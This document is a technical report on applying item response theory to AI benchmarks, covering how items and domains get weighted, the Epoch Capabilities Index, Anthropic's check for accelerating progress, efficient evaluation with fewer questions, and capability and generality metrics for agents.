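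Most of the gaps were small. In the groups Lacourly and colleagues tabulate, the average gap in ability was between 0.10 and 0.16 on a scale that ran from about −2.5 to 4.2, though the largest gap was 0.85. They found a similar pattern with the three-parameter model and replicated the analysis on an international test. Their derivation shows that the problem comes from the model's mathematics, not from a badly made exam.

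Whether this is a mistake in the model depends on what the score is for. If strong and weak agents solve an item at nearly the same rate, solving it is weak evidence of ability, even if few agents do, so an ability estimate should give the item little weight. But an exam score is also a reward, and it's hard to explain to a student why solving more and harder problems led to a lower mark. Lacourly and colleagues conclude that testers should justify a complex model by real gains, such as better predictions, before using it to decide who gets into university.

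### With guessing, hard successes can count for less

The three-parameter model does let difficulty affect how much an answer counts, but not in the direction most people would expect. Write L for σ(a(θ − b)), so that P = L + (1 − L)c. One can read this as saying that the agent knows the answer with probability L, and otherwise guesses correctly with probability c. Now the slope of P is a(1 − c)L(1 − L), while 1 − P equals (1 − c)(1 − L). Putting these into the derivative of the log likelihood gives

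Σa(L/P)(x − P) = 0.

Each item's weight is now a × L/P. On the reading above, L/P is the probability that a correct answer came from knowledge rather than a guess. For an agent with an ability of 0 and four-option items with a = 1 and c = 0.25, L/P is 0.97 at difficulty −2 and 0.35 at difficulty 2, so a success on the harder item counts for about a third as much.

This can change ability estimates substantially. If the five items from the Rasch example are multiple-choice questions with c = 0.25, the agent that solves the three easiest has an estimated ability of 0.30. The agent that solves the three hardest has no finite estimate, because the likelihood keeps rising as θ falls, which means the model fits its record best by treating every answer as a guess.

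*Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models* (2009) points out that, with a guessing parameter c in the model, the expression in the score equation no longer moves in one direction as θ changes, so the equation can have more than one solution. It also shows that an item is most informative when c = 0, so a procedure free to choose the most informative items would use only those that nobody can guess.

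The discount for hard successes makes sense only where guessing could plausibly work. An agent that correctly proves a difficult theorem almost certainly didn't guess, so a model with c = 0.25 would discount its success far too much.

### When difficulty does matter

Ability estimates need to account for item difficulty when agents take different items. Suppose one agent solves two of three items with difficulties −2, −1 and 0, while another solves two of three with difficulties 0, 1 and 2. Both have a success rate of 67%, but their estimated abilities in the Rasch model are −0.20 and 1.80. The gap of 2 equals the difference in difficulty between the two sets.

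Item difficulties have to be on a common scale, which requires enough overlap in which agents took which items. If one group of agents took only the first set and another group took only the second, we could not tell from the results whether the second set was harder or the second group was weaker. Chen and colleagues explain that, given enough overlap, the usual fitting methods put all the items on one scale automatically.

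Adaptive tests take advantage of this. After each answer, a computer updates its estimate of the agent's ability and picks an item that should be informative at that level. In the Rasch model, this is an item the agent has about an even chance of solving. Strong and weak agents can then both end up solving about half their items, so nearly all the information about their ability comes from how hard those items were.

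Jo and Wilson used an adaptive test to evaluate seven open language models on eight kinds of task. One Qwen model was equally accurate at detecting sarcasm and at judging whether any word in a list belongs to a given category, but its estimated ability was higher on the category task because those questions were harder. Ranking the models by accuracy and by ability gave mostly the same order, though ability sometimes separated models that accuracy could not.

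Difficulty also helps to spot strange results. A person-fit statistic measures how surprising an agent's pattern of answers is, given its estimated ability. A simple version averages (x − P)² / (P(1 − P)) over the items, and should be about 1 if the model is right. In the five-item Rasch example, the agent that solved the three easiest items scores 0.35, and the agent that solved the three hardest scores 4.9. Five items are too few to conclude much, but on a long test a value like 4.9 would be a clear warning. The agent may have seen the hard items during training, or what makes items hard for other agents may not make them hard for this one. The statistic doesn't correct the ability estimate, which is still 0.59 for both agents.

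### How domain weights enter without anyone choosing them

None of these formulas includes a term for an item's domain. But the Rasch model gives every item the same weight, so on a test with 20 mathematics items and 5 language items, mathematics has 80% of the total weight. The two-parameter model instead weights items by their discriminations, which it estimates from the data, and these weights can favour the larger domain even more.

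A linear factor model makes this easy to calculate. Chen and colleagues describe item response models as factor models for results that fall into categories, such as solved and not solved. In a factor model, each item has a loading, which measures how closely the item follows the hidden factor, much like discrimination. A simple stand-in for the hidden factor is the first principal component, the weighted sum of item scores that captures the most variation between agents.

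Suppose any two items from the same domain have a correlation of 0.5, and any two from different domains have a correlation of 0.2. Let m be the weight of each mathematics item and l the weight of each language item. The weights of a principal component must satisfy

10.5m + l = λm

4m + 3l = λl

for some number λ, and the first component has the largest λ. The 10.5 is a mathematics item's correlation of 1 with itself plus 19 correlations of 0.5 with the other mathematics items. The l in the first equation comes from its five correlations of 0.2 with the language items. The second equation does the same for a language item. The largest solution is λ = 11, which gives l = m/2.

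So each language item gets half the weight of a mathematics item. The mathematics items have a total weight of 20 and the language items 2.5, so mathematics makes up 89% of the total. This happens because an item gets a high weight when it agrees with the other items, and most of the other items are mathematics, not because anyone decided that mathematics was eight times as important.

The weights can decide who wins. Suppose all the items have the same overall success rate, and compare two agents:

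| | Mathematics (of 20) | Language (of 5) | Items solved | First-component total | Average of the two domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent M | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 37.5% |
| Agent N | 12 | 5 | 17 | 14.5 | 80% |

N solves more items and does far better when the domains count equally, but M has the higher first-component total.

The usual checks might not catch this. The first component accounts for 44% of the variation between agents, which looks like good evidence for a single ability. Lacourly and colleagues accepted a single dimension for the Chilean test when the first factor explained only 18%. A tester who dropped items that didn't fit would probably drop language items first, which would give mathematics even more weight.

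A full two-parameter model would give somewhat different numbers, but it too bases an item's weight on how well the item agrees with the rest. The result depends on the agents as well as the items. If the correlation between domains were 0.5 instead of 0.2, every item would get the same weight and mathematics would have 80% of the total weight. If it were zero, the first component would give language no weight. The more a small domain differs from the rest of the test, the less it counts, even though such a domain adds the most new information.

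*Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales*, a guide for health and social researchers, notes that weighted and unweighted totals generally perform about equally well. That is true here if the unweighted total is a plain count of items solved, which has a correlation of 0.99 with the first-component total across all agents. But the first-component total has a correlation of only 0.87 with a score that gives the two domains equal weight. The choice between item response models therefore matters less in this example than the decision to write 20 mathematics items and only 5 language items.

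Testers can also accept that the score is a mixture and model it as one. *Unidimensional calibrations and interpretations of composite traits for multidimensional tests* (Leucht and Miller, 1992) tests a two-stage method for such composites on simulated data. The method made the estimates more robust and the scores easier to interpret, with almost no loss of fit. Testers could instead write 15 more language items. If the correlations stayed the same, each domain would then have exactly half the weight, but only because someone chose to give both domains the same number of items.

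## Item response theory applied to current AI models

AI researchers first applied item response theory to classifiers, which are programs that sort examples into classes. In 2019 Fernando Martínez-Plumed and colleagues treated classifiers as the test-takers and examples as the items, so each example had its own difficulty and discrimination. An example with the wrong label can have a negative discrimination, like a test item with the wrong answer key, so researchers could use the method to find faults in a dataset as well as to rank classifiers.

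Researchers can test all classifiers on the same benchmark, but they rarely do this with language models from different years, because few benchmarks suit both an old model and a new one. GPT-2, from 2019, and its weaker predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, so their scores wouldn't show which is better. Much of the recent work is about comparing models that were tested on different benchmarks.

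### Whole benchmarks as items

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, treat each benchmark as a single item. The authors work at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, and at Google DeepMind, which funded the paper. Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is the two-parameter curve:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

C_m is the model's ability (Ho and colleagues call it "capability"), D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. The slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. Scores rise sharply as models pass a certain level if all the questions are about that hard, and gradually if the questions range from easy to very hard.

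Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with three or fewer scores, because a model links benchmarks only if it has taken several of them. They estimated abilities, difficulties and slopes by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. To set the scale's zero and unit, they gave WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the first GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

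One check on the result compares the abilities with time horizons, a separate measure based on how long tasks take people. A straight line from ability to the logarithm of the time horizon, fitted on about 60% of the models, explained 85% of the variation in the rest (an R² of 0.85). The median R² for single benchmarks was 0.62. FrontierMath alone reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon, and a high R² is easy to get with so few.

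The formula also predicts individual scores fairly well, with an average R² of 0.81 for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its ability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code and Google DeepMind optimises more for images.

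Difficulty estimates are less reliable for the hardest benchmarks. When almost every model scores near zero, it is hard to tell from the scores how difficult a benchmark is. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI now publishes a regularly updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The ECI uses the same curve as before, but according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the new fit is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for every ability, difficulty and slope.

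A model's actual score will usually differ from its expected score μ. Epoch describes the scatter with a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, and gives it a standard deviation of

2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ)).

This equals σ_b when the expected score is 50% and falls to 0 when the expected score is 0% or 100%. Each benchmark has its own σ_b because some give noisier results than others. To set the scale's zero point and unit, Epoch first makes the difficulties add up to 0 and the slopes multiply to 1. It then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. These two models have no margin of error, since every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

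Epoch illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of visual pattern puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at an ECI of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at an ECI of 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at an ECI of 150 | 59% | 72% |
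| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Near the middle of each benchmark's curve, a gain of ten percentage points implies about five more ECI points on WeirdML and about two more on ARC-AGI. An accidental gain of that size therefore causes a larger error in a model's estimated ability if the estimate relies on WeirdML alone than if it relies on ARC-AGI alone.

On data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI put four models within a point and a half of each other at the top:

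| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |

Each interval is about six points wide, so the order of the four is very uncertain. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, the gap between first and fourth place equals about five weeks of progress. Among models without such reasoning, the best score rose by 6 points a year.

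### Indices for single domains

Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. It keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's ability using only its scores in that domain. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well in mathematics as expected of a model with a general index of 160, but less well elsewhere. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that Claude models tended to score higher on the software engineering index than on the general index, and lower on the mathematics index.

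These indices can show a sudden jump by one model, or a family of models going from lagging to leading in a domain. But they can't be used to tell whether AI is improving faster at mathematics or at coding, because the method makes each one rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

Epoch AI's general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch added 34 of them and fitted everything again. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that, on the resulting index, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. These leads could not have had much effect on the general index, where hacking skill had hardly any weight because few benchmarks tested it, not because anyone had decided it was unimportant.

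### What decides how much a benchmark counts

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the index as giving more weight to the benchmarks "that carry the most signal". Nobody sets these weights by hand, but they can be derived from the fitting method.

Take the least-squares fit first. Ho and colleagues used it for all their estimates, and Epoch still uses it to estimate abilities in the domain indices. Leaving aside the small penalty, a model's best ability is the one at which

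Σ αμ(1 − μ)(s − μ) = 0,

where s is the model's actual score on a benchmark and μ is its expected score. In the two-parameter model for single items, the weight is the discrimination alone. Here there is an extra factor, μ(1 − μ), which is largest at 50% and close to zero near 0% and 100%. So the same benchmark can have different weights for different models. At an ECI of 145.4, ARC-AGI counts 2.6 times as much as WeirdML. At 162.5, the level of Claude Fable 5, WeirdML counts 2.4 times as much as ARC-AGI, because the curve for ARC-AGI has nearly levelled off.

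In the Bayesian version, noise matters too. For scores that aren't close to 0% or 100%, the weight is roughly

α / σ_b²,

because the μ(1 − μ) in the slope of the curve cancels with the one in the variance. Halving a benchmark's noise therefore quadruples its weight.

Calling σ_b "noise" is slightly misleading, because it covers anything that moves scores away from the curve, including skills that the other benchmarks don't share as well as luck and differences in how people ran the test. Suppose a benchmark measured spatial reasoning perfectly, but models that were good at everything else were often bad at it. The fit would give the benchmark a low slope, a high σ_b or both, so it would have little effect on any model's score. The language items in the earlier example lost influence to the mathematics items in much the same way.

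The FAQ also describes results on harder benchmarks as more informative about general ability. That is true for the strongest models, which all score near 100% on easy benchmarks. But the formula has no bonus for difficulty, and an easy benchmark is more informative about a weak model than FrontierMath is.

A benchmark directly affects a model's estimated ability only if the model has been tested on it. Epoch AI requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, but some models are still poorly measured. Qwen3-Max, for example, has an ECI of 143.8, with an interval of 140.5 to 157.8. Developers can also choose which scores to publish. To limit this effect, Epoch runs some benchmarks itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, but developers can still train their models to do well on popular tests. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively,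 which would make those models look closer to the best closed models than they are.

Finally, someone has to decide what counts as a benchmark. Epoch looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. Ho and colleagues suspect that their own set leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also note that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would be "essentially tantamount" to doubling its weight, even though no answers changed. Splitting language into reading and writing raises the same problem, which arises here even though the method has no explicit domain weights. Conversely, the roughly 16,000 questions of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, enter the fit as a single score.

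### Do the benchmarks measure one ability?

The index would be fairly robust to these choices if all benchmarks measured the same thing. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* tests whether they do by applying principal component analysis to the scores. The analysis uses benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and fills in each missing score from the five most similar cases.

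The first component accounts for about half of the variation. Its weights are all positive and fairly even. Among the benchmarks that make up most of the total, they range from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A model that does well on one benchmark therefore tends to do well on the others.

The second component is only borderline significant. Benchmarks that involve using a computer or completing office tasks have positive weights on it, while video understanding, visual physics and the hardest mathematics have negative ones. The five models with the highest values are all Claude models and the five with the lowest are all from OpenAI, so Epoch calls the component "Claudiness".

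Correlations between pairs of benchmarks support a similar conclusion. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If the categories reflected separate abilities, the difference would probably be bigger.

But much of this agreement could arise because models improve over time. Suppose skill at mathematics and skill at coding are unrelated among models released in the same month, but both improve every year. If the standard deviation due to release date is three times the standard deviation among models of the same age for each skill, the correlation across all models is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. Epoch gives the same warning about its own correlations, since some benchmarks have results for models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart will rank the same way on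 almost any test. The match between ability and time horizons has the same problem, because both rise with release date. Filling in missing scores from similar cases may also make the data look more one-dimensional than they are.

Epoch considers two explanations for the large first component. Models might have a single underlying ability, so that improving it helps with everything. Or they might have many separate abilities that improve together because customers want all of them and developers work on all of them. Benchmark scores look nearly the same either way. Epoch treats Claudiness as a little evidence for the second explanation, since Anthropic has concentrated on coding agents and its models haven't turned out exceptional at advanced mathematics. It sees stronger evidence in how much developers spend on specialised training data, though they might spend as much even if training in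 one area helped a lot in others.

The difference matters for highly specialised models, which the FAQ warns may get low scores despite being very capable in their domain. DeepSeek Coder 33B, a model for writing code, and Yi-34B, a general model of about the same size, came out on the same day in November 2023. Their ECIs are 95.6 and 117.0, and the intervals don't overlap. The coding model scores about the same as LLaMA-7B, a general model that is eight months older and less than a quarter the size, so the scores would be of very little help to a programmer choosing between those two.

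### Looking for acceleration at Anthropic

Anthropic uses an internal version of the index to check whether its models are improving faster than before. It wants to know whether AI has begun to speed up AI research, and in particular whether it has doubled the pace of progress. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a fit with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models and benchmarks link the internal results to the public ones, so Anthropic calls its measure the Anthropic ECI and warns against comparing it with Epoch's.

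The test for acceleration has three steps:

1. Keep only the models that set a new high for Anthropic.
2. Choose a breakpoint and fit one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it.
3. Divide the later slope by the earlier one.

Anthropic tried three breakpoints, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, so progress had sped up, but how much depended heavily on the breakpoint.

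Most of the benchmarks were too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely, so the estimate of its ability has wide error bars. Anthropic said its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks, because a different reasonable selection could make the model look stronger or weaker. Anthropic used the benchmarks it already tracked and acknowledged that this is also a form of selection.

Ho and colleagues tested a method similar to Anthropic's on simulated data. It usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. Anthropic's procedure differs in its details and may have a different false-alarm rate, but the result is a reason not to rely on a change in slope alone.

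Even a real change in slope doesn't reveal its cause. Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace of its research:

- Staff who had made the main advances reported in interviews that they had done so without much help from AI.
- Any speed-up before Mythos Preview would be due to earlier models, not to Mythos Preview itself.
- Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power, so Anthropic put the effect on overall progress below a factor of two.
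- Early reports of major discoveries by the model turned out to be exaggerated when Anthropic followed them up.

The interviews are the most direct evidence, but outsiders can't check them because Anthropic shared the details of the advances only with some external reviewers. Anthropic continued to track the measure in its system card for Claude Opus 5, which it released in July 2026.

### Fitting individual questions

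Ho and colleagues would have preferred to use individual questions. Splitting a benchmark would then not matter, because the fit would use the same questions however they were grouped. An imbalance, such as 20 mathematics questions and 5 language questions, would still affect the results. But many benchmarks publish only averages. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which presents a shared repository of evaluation results, describes the cost of collecting answers to individual questions as a frequent bottleneck for this kind of research.

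Datasets can be too large for standard software. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, fitted the two-parameter model to 2,211 language models on six benchmarks, the largest of which had 12,032 questions. A widely used program called mirt failed to produce a result on four of the six. Causes of such failures include very hard questions that almost every model gets wrong and questions that models have seen in training.

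Their own method replaces the likelihood with a simpler quadratic function that equals it at the current estimate and never exceeds it elsewhere. Increasing this function is easy and always increases the likelihood too, so the program repeats the step until the gains become negligible. The method was 41 to 86 times faster than the fastest alternative, but it doesn't allow negative discriminations. A question with a wrong answer key would therefore get a discrimination of zero and look merely uninformative, whereas Martínez-Plumed's approach could reveal the error by giving the question a negative discrimination.

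Estimating the difficulty and discrimination of questions accurately requires many models, even when there are many questions. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) reports simulations in which the errors in these estimates fell in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of distinct models. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many models. Asking one model the same question repeatedly gives a better estimate of that model's chance of success, but doesn't increase N.

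Related models make this worse. Many public models are modified versions of a few others and share their strengths and gaps. Suppose 100 models come from ten families of ten, and the errors of any two models in a family have a correlation of 0.5. The standard formula for clustered samples gives an effective sample size of

100 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 18.

The errors in the estimated difficulties would then be more than twice as large as they would be with 100 unrelated models.

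### Using probabilities as partial answers

Takayama and Shimizu get more information from each model by using the probability it gives to the correct option. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 and one that gives it 0.4, just ahead of the other options, would both normally get full marks. Their fractional-response method enters the probability itself, so the x in the two-parameter equation

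Σa(x − P) = 0

can be any number from 0 to 1. Models that report only their answers still enter as 0 or 1, and both kinds of data share one scale.

In the simulations, adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 models without them gave slightly more accurate estimates of difficulty and discrimination than adding another 100 models without them. But adding a few models without probabilities to a group that had them made the estimates worse at first, because the method gives every response equal weight, however noisy it is.

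The method assumes that a model's average probability for the correct answer equals its chance of answering correctly, but real data don't fit this assumption well. Takayama and Shimizu combined two public collections of MMLU results, one with probabilities and one with answers marked right or wrong. For the 22 models in both collections, the marked answers tended to give higher ability estimates. Most of the gap seems to arise because the model's most probable option is taken as its answer. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.6 on every question would get every question right.

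Takayama and Shimizu also found that the relation between average probability and ability can depend on a model's family. In the part of MMLU about government and politics, models derived from Mistral formed a separate band. The bands nearly merged when they weighted each question by its discrimination, but they caution that this doesn't mean the families are alike, since the equation above forces the weighted average to match the ability estimate.

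Questions about government and politics had an average discrimination of 1.93, compared with 0.16 for high-school mathematics, where 121 of the 270 questions had a discrimination of zero. Each subject had its own scale, so the averages aren't strictly comparable, but the mathematics questions clearly did little to separate these models. Most of the data came from models that had to choose an option without working anything out first. The same questions might separate strong models from weak ones quite well if the models could reason before answering.

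Probabilities can also be used only with certain models. Many companies don't reveal them, and for a model that reasons before it answers, the probability of an immediate answer isn't the relevant one. For most leading models, testers have to work only from whether each answer was right or wrong.

### Testing a new model with fewer questions

Once testers know the difficulty and discrimination of each question, they can measure a new AI model with a small part of a benchmark. In the two-parameter model, a question gives a²P(1 − P) of information, where a is its discrimination and P is the AI model's chance of answering correctly. When that chance is 50%, one question with a discrimination of 2 gives as much information as sixteen questions with a discrimination of 0.5, so testers lose little information by leaving out questions with low discrimination.

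*Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory* (2026) applies this idea to questions that combine text and images. Its method first estimated the questions' characteristics from 10% of all model-question pairs. It then selected 3% of the questions, and the ranking of models on these had a correlation above 0.84 with their ranking on the whole benchmark. The comparison methods needed half of the questions to do as well.

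Selecting questions by their estimated discrimination has some risks. If only a few models supplied the data, the questions with the highest estimates will include many whose estimates are too high by luck. An adaptive test can also give a small domain with distinctive questions even less weight than the full benchmark did, and may drop it entirely, because such questions tend to have low discriminations.

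The evidence is mixed on whether ability estimates predict results on other questions. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (2026) used the Rasch model to predict an AI model's full score from a few answers. On WMT-14, a translation benchmark, this method did much worse than every other method tested, including methods that compare a new model's answers with those of earlier models. But combining the Rasch ability estimate with such a comparison and the plain score on the sampled questions gave the best or nearly the best predictions in 14 of 16 settings. So the ability estimate was useful, but it left out information about which models behave alike.

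*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) finds that item response theory recovers the true ranking much better than simple averaging when models have taken different parts of a test. However, much of its data came from a simulation based on the two-parameter model. The simulation shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but real AI models may not satisfy them.

### Accuracy and ability as different theories

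The multimodal method counts as successful if it reproduces the ranking from the full benchmark. This test judges ability estimates against average accuracy, even though people often recommend such estimates because they think average accuracy is flawed.

Jo and Wilson argue that the two scores rest on different theories of what it means to be capable. Average accuracy fits classical test theory, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error:

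observed score = true score + error.

The true score is the accuracy a model would have on an unlimited number of questions of the same kind, so changing the mix of questions changes what it measures. In item response theory, by contrast, the mix mainly affects how precisely one can estimate the model's hidden ability.

Which score is better depends on the use. For a company that wants to automate work much like the questions in a benchmark, accuracy on all of those questions matters, including the ones with low discrimination. Someone comparing models from 2023 and 2026 that have no benchmark in common can't compare their average scores, and needs a scale like the ECI.

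Jo and Wilson argue that even a simple average score involves assumptions about which differences between questions matter. They are responding to the objection that benchmarks are just engineering tools, and that developers need a simple number to tell them whether a change helped, not a theory of capability. They accept that an average can serve this purpose, but people also tend to reuse the number later as evidence about general progress. Jo and Wilson suggest that evaluators state what a higher score is supposed to mean and, where possible, repeat the analysis under another plausible theory. For the ECI, one such check would be to see whether the same model still leads when each domain is weighted equally.

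## Agent characteristic curves: capability and generality

An agent characteristic curve, the counterpart of an item characteristic curve, shows how one agent's success rate changes as items get harder. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) summarises this curve with two numbers. Capability measures how far up the difficulty scale the agent gets. Generality measures how close the curve is to a step, where the agent solves every item up to some difficulty and none beyond it.

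The idea of generality comes from an earlier paper by Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, who explain it with a pocket calculator. An ordinary calculator can't multiply very long numbers, but it's still a general tool for multiplication because it fails only on hard problems. A calculator that could multiply only even numbers wouldn't be general, because it would fail on some of the easiest problems. The earlier paper estimated difficulty from the results of a set of AI systems, so its scores depended on which systems were included. The 2021 version can start from any difficulty scale.

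### Capability as an area

Write ψ(h) for the agent's success rate on items of difficulty h. Capability is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ψ(h) dh, from h = 0 upwards.

An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder has a capability of 5. Since ψ is a proportion, capability, the area under the curve, has the same unit as difficulty. For a smooth S-shaped curve, one could instead use the difficulty at which success drops fastest. But real curves are often jagged, and the area can be computed without fitting a model to them.

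Agents C and D from the start of this report show how capability differs from an average. C solved 100%, 90%, 70%, 40% and 10% of the items at five levels, and D solved 60% at every level. If each level is one unit wide, their capabilities are 3.1 and 3.0. If the testers tripled the number of items at the hardest level, C's average would fall from 62% to 47%, well below D's 60%, but neither capability would change. The number of items at each difficulty affects only how precisely we know the curve. The mix of subjects at each difficulty still matters, because ψ(h) is an average over the items at difficulty h.

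Capability can also be calculated without a reliability threshold. The agent that passed level 9 but had an unbroken run of only two levels has a capability of 7.85 out of 10.

The formula does not refer to other agents, so testers can calculate a single agent's capability without comparing it with others if difficulty comes from the items themselves, such as the size of a maze. The usual estimates in item response theory depend on which other agents are in the data. Capability also depends on other agents if their results are used to set the difficulties.

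### Spread and generality

To see where the formula for generality comes from, consider the average difficulty of the items an agent solves, counting each stretch of the difficulty scale equally. This average is ∫hψ(h)dh divided by Ψ. For a clean step it is exactly half the capability. An agent that solves everything up to 5 has an average of 2.5. If the agent swaps some easy successes for harder ones, its capability can stay the same while the average rises. So twice the average minus the capability is zero for a clean step and positive for any other curve. Multiplying this difference by Ψ and taking the square root gives the spread, which is again in units of difficulty:

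S = √(2∫hψ(h)dh − Ψ²).

Generality is 1/S, so it is infinite for a clean step.

If the curve never rises, the agent can be treated as having a limit that varies from one attempt to the next, and as solving an item whenever the item's difficulty is below that attempt's limit. Then ψ(h) is the chance that the limit exceeds h, capability is the average limit, and spread is the limit's standard deviation. If the scale starts with items that everyone solves, every agent in the Rasch model has the same spread, about 1.8 units. Generality therefore measures a difference between agents that the Rasch model rules out.

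Spread depends on the unit of difficulty, so Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also define a normalised version for tests whose difficulties run from 0 to some maximum q. For a given capability, S² is smallest, at 0, for a clean step, and largest, at 2Ψ(q − Ψ), for an agent that solves only the hardest items. It is exactly halfway between for an agent with the same success rate at every difficulty. Let

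x = 1 − S² / (Ψ(q − Ψ)).

Normalised generality is the square root of x, or −√(−x) if x is negative. (The published formula has an ordinary square root, which has no real value for agents with a low spread, so the sign needs separate treatment.) It runs from −1 to +1. All five agents below have a capability of 5 on a scale from 0 to 10:

| What the agent solves | Spread | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|
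| Everything up to 5 | 0 | 1 |
| A share that falls steadily from 100% at 0 to 0% at 10 | 2.9 | 0.82 |
| Nothing up to 1, then everything from 1 to 6 | 3.2 | 0.77 |
| Half of the items at every difficulty | 5 | 0 |
| Only items above 5 | 7.1 | −1 |

The agent that fails all the easiest items gets nearly the same generality as the one that declines steadily, though someone with many easy tasks would much prefer the second agent. A generality of 0 is also ambiguous, because an agent that solves half the items at every difficulty might succeed at random, or it might solve every mathematics item and no language items. The curve is therefore worth examining alongside the capability and generality values.

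Normalised generality also depends on the range of difficulties in the test. If testers added items of difficulty 10 to 20 and the steadily declining agent solved none of them, its normalised generality would rise from 0.82 to 0.94.

Solving more hard items can make an agent less general. A small increase in success at difficulty h changes S² in proportion to h − Ψ, so the spread shrinks if the items are below the agent's capability Ψ and grows if they are above it. For example, an agent that starts to prove hard theorems but still makes mistakes in arithmetic becomes more capable, and its spread grows.

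Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, recommend generality as the basis for evaluating language models, partly because an average can't be used to predict how a system will do on a different mix of tasks. They cite the 2021 formula as the source of their formula for spread, but the two differ. Theirs measures how far an agent's successes lie from their own average difficulty. An agent that solves every item up to difficulty 5 and an agent that solves only items from 5 to 10 both have a spread of 3.2, so the formula doesn't show whether an agent has mastered the easy tasks.

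### Why not compare scores across domains?

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues object to the more familiar idea that an agent is general if it does about equally well in every domain. In their example, two agents each take six tasks of four items, and both solve 15 of the 24 items. One gets something right on every task, and its scores have a variance of 0.016. The other fails two tasks completely and has a variance of 0.203, so it looks more specialised.

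That conclusion has three problems. A score of 75% on one task may not be equivalent to 75% on another. The result also depends on how the testers group the items. If they sort the same 24 items into four different domains, the seemingly general agent gets nothing right in one of them. The tasks also differ in difficulty. The agent with the uneven scores is consistently good at easy items and gets sharply worse as they get harder, while the other makes mistakes at every level of difficulty. When the results are ordered by difficulty, the "specialist" looks like the more general of the two.

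I think the grouping problem is the most serious, because it let us change the winner by splitting language into reading and writing. Generality avoids this problem because its formula doesn't use domain labels, but the result then depends entirely on the difficulty numbers.

If those numbers are right, fully general agents are very predictable. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues list two properties that they call transitivity:

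- Task transitivity: if a fully general agent solves a task, it also solves every easier task.
- Agent transitivity: if two agents are fully general, the one with the higher capability solves everything that the other solves.

These are the properties of a Guttman scale, so domain weights couldn't change how such agents rank. Less general agents don't have to follow this pattern. In a competition for programs that play many video games, for example, different programs did best on different games.

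### People, rats and classifiers

If more capable agents were always more general, there would be little reason to report both numbers. The 2021 experiments found no fixed relationship between them:

| Test | Agents | Source of difficulty | Mean normalised generality | Correlation between capability and normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | Features of the maze, such as its size | 0.31 | 0.03 |
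| Letter series | 48 people | Complexity of the solution | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Object recognition | 8 groups of people, monkeys or neural networks | Distortion of the image | not given | 0.92 |
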